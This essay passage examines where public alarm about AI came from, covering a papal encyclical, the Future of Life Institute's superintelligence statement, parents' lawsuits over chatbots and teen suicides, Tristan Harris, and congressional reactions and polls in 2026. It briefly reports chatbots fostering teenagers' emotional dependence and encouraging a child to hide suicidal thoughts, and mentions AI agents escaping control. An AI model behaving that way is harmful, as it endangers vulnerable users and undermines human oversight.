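Leo probably did not get his main fears from AI companies. Vatican officials have held talks with technology firms for a decade and would not say who contributed to the encyclical, so some influence is possible. But his argument about work develops one that the Church has made since 1891, and within days of his election in 2025 he called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. He is a fairly independent source on work and concentrated power, but he has no separate evidence about whether people will lose control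 of AI.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023, had already brought clergy and AI researchers together. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could develop it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported developing it.

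Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed a call to ban AI superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Yoshua Bengio, two evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's national security adviser and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

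The signatories made the same demand for different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objected to machines that "nobody knows how to control". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wrote that "prudence demands we listen" when AI researchers warn of extinction.

Beall was openly relying on the researchers. By Alvin Goldman's reasoning, people who rely on others in this way add evidence only if they have checked the claims they pass on. Most of the 134,015 signatories could not have done so. The mix of left and right does show that the demand was not partisan.

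A day after the launch, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome signed their own statement, as Christian Daily reported in *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Clergy had evidently picked up researchers' language about control or arrived at similar words themselves. But "human control" can mean either that a doctor makes the final decision about a patient or that people can switch off a superintelligence.

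Scientists can exaggerate for a cause as easily as clergy can. With its statement, the institute released a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, who researches AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95% would include people with no opinion and people who wanted a few rules but still hoped that America would reach superintelligence first.

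### Parents and chatbots

Parents who campaigned against chatbots learned of the danger from their own children's experiences rather than from AI researchers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She argued that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots and that the company had designed them to create such dependence. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

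This part of the AI alarm closely resembles the comic-book scare, which also involved worried parents, a Senate hearing and companies that denied responsibility. OpenAI said that it had not caused Adam's death and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

But the parents' evidence was better than Fredric Wertham's. Wertham described case notes that nobody else could read, while the Raines had a record of what the chatbot wrote, which a court could compare with the company's copy. Individual cases can't show how often chatbots do harm. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so many teenagers who harm themselves would have used one even if they had no effect. A conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a child to hide suicidal thoughts is much stronger evidence of harm than the fact that the child used it.

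Companies responded to the parents fairly quickly. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. But the researchers who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 did not get one. Restricting one product for one age group costs a company much less than stopping the training of its best models, so the difference in response does not show which danger companies took more seriously.

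Campaigners who warn of human extinction from AI have since taken up the parents' cause. In February 2026 Hardin's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The next month it agreed to work with Florida's state agencies on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. The institute may simply care about both dangers, but there is also a tactical reason to campaign on both, since Trippenbach and colleagues had found that messages about relationships and mental health raised people's concern about AI.

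### Tristan Harris

Tristan Harris is both a technologist and a moral entrepreneur. He worked at Google as a design ethicist and in 2013 circulated a presentation urging colleagues to distract users less. After leaving, he campaigned against social media designed to be addictive, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and appeared in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In 2023 he turned to AI, giving a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" with his co-founder Aza Raskin.

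Harris counts as an insider on only some of the dangers. He knows from his own work how designers hold people's attention, which is relevant to chatbots that flatter lonely teenagers, and his organisation advised the lawyers in Garcia's case. But he had not built large AI models, so he relied on other people's judgement about loss of control.

He did not always pass that judgement on carefully. In the 2023 talk, he and Raskin told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from people's inability to control AI. They presented an uncertain median from a small sample as the opinion of the whole profession. The figure came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of about 700 researchers. Only some of them were asked that question, and it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

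Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does to teenagers, so Harris's earlier campaign doesn't help much in judging this one. But it gave him an audience and an organisation, and a new alarm can spread faster when campaigners from an old one are ready to take it up.

### Congress in September 2026

Politicians reacted to AI company staff more directly than the pope or the parents had. Within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One Republican asked for a special session on AI, a Democratic senator wanted a new committee, and a House Democrat promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch".

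In 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In 2026, he used a television talk show appearance to point to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). A few days later he said his committee was "working hard" on a possible bill but questioned whether the parties would agree. The timing suggests he was responding to the insiders' warnings, though his party also faced midterm elections in November and many voters disliked AI.

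Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, already had reasons to distrust AI companies after decades of attacking corporate power. In October 2025 his committee staff published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, a figure they produced with the help of ChatGPT. On 23 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

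The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". That fear came from AI researchers, some of whom endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

Other politicians were unmoved. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

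By 29 September, talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Two days later, Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

Solender's headline called the reaction in Congress a "panic", and some members were clearly in a hurry. But in the sociologists' sense, a panic also has to be out of proportion to the harm, and a reporter cannot establish that by watching how politicians react. The people who controlled the government were also playing the danger down. During the comics scare, by contrast, thirteen states had passed restrictions by July 1955.

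### Where each fear began

People who say that "the AI alarm" started with insiders are combining several alarms with different origins.

| Fear | Who pressed it first | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Mathematicians and online writers, then AI researchers and lab staff | How AI agents behave in tests and incidents, but not the catastrophe itself |
| Chatbots harm children | Parents | Records of conversations and, with time, rates of harm |
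| AI takes people's jobs | Workers and unions, later joined by AI executives | Employment and wages |
| Data centres burden their neighbours | Local residents | Electricity bills, water use and noise |

Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit how studios used AI. Two years later, the AI executive Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He was repeating a fear that workers already had, although he knew more than they did about what the next models could do.

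Residents near data centres needed no inside knowledge to complain, and the companies had strong reasons to disagree with them. House leaders acted on the residents' complaint first. In the week after Coxon resigned, Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and showed no sign of preparing a broader one on AI.

AI's makers warned about losing control of the technology before politicians did. On the other three fears, they mostly took up the public's concerns later or resisted them. The contrast with earlier panics therefore holds for catastrophic AI risk but not for much else that people dislike about AI.

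### What the polls can show

Most Americans shared at least some of these fears. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a separate poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

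Neither result shows what caused the concern. Coxon's post, the escapes of AI agents and decades of films could all have contributed, and one poll taken afterwards cannot separate their effects. To measure Coxon's effect, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question just before he resigned, and even then other news that month could explain a change. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had changed little since March, with 53% expecting more harm. Opinion of everyday AI was evidently poor before the September warnings, though fear of extinction may still have grown.

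The word "concerned" also covers very different beliefs. Someone could reasonably be concerned about extinction whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. A person who says that AI is developing too fast may be worried about their job, their children or their electricity bill.

Americans only partly shared the researchers' view. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% had both that concern and little or no trust in the leaders. They may have believed the researchers who resigned from these companies but distrusted the executives.

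### Whether the newcomers make it a panic

Moralists can join a justified alarm as easily as a false one, so the involvement of clergy and politicians is not a reason to dismiss the AI alarm. If prominent clergy are equally likely to take up an alarm of this size whether or not the danger is real, the encyclical should not change a reader's estimate of the danger.

The newcomers can still make the public's alarm excessive. Suppose careful researchers are right that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. If campaigners persuaded most people that it would almost certainly kill them by 2030, the public's alarm would be excessive even though the original warning was sound. The quarter of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned would also be wrong, because they would be worrying too little.

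An alarm can also be a panic when insiders raised it first. Biologists started the alarm over recombinant DNA, and their fears were already excessive before the mayor of Cambridge held his hearings.

It makes more sense to judge each fear separately. Employment figures might show that the fear for jobs was exaggerated, and court records might show that the fear for children was not. Neither result would reveal much about whether humans can control a superintelligence, even though many of the same people now campaign on all three issues.
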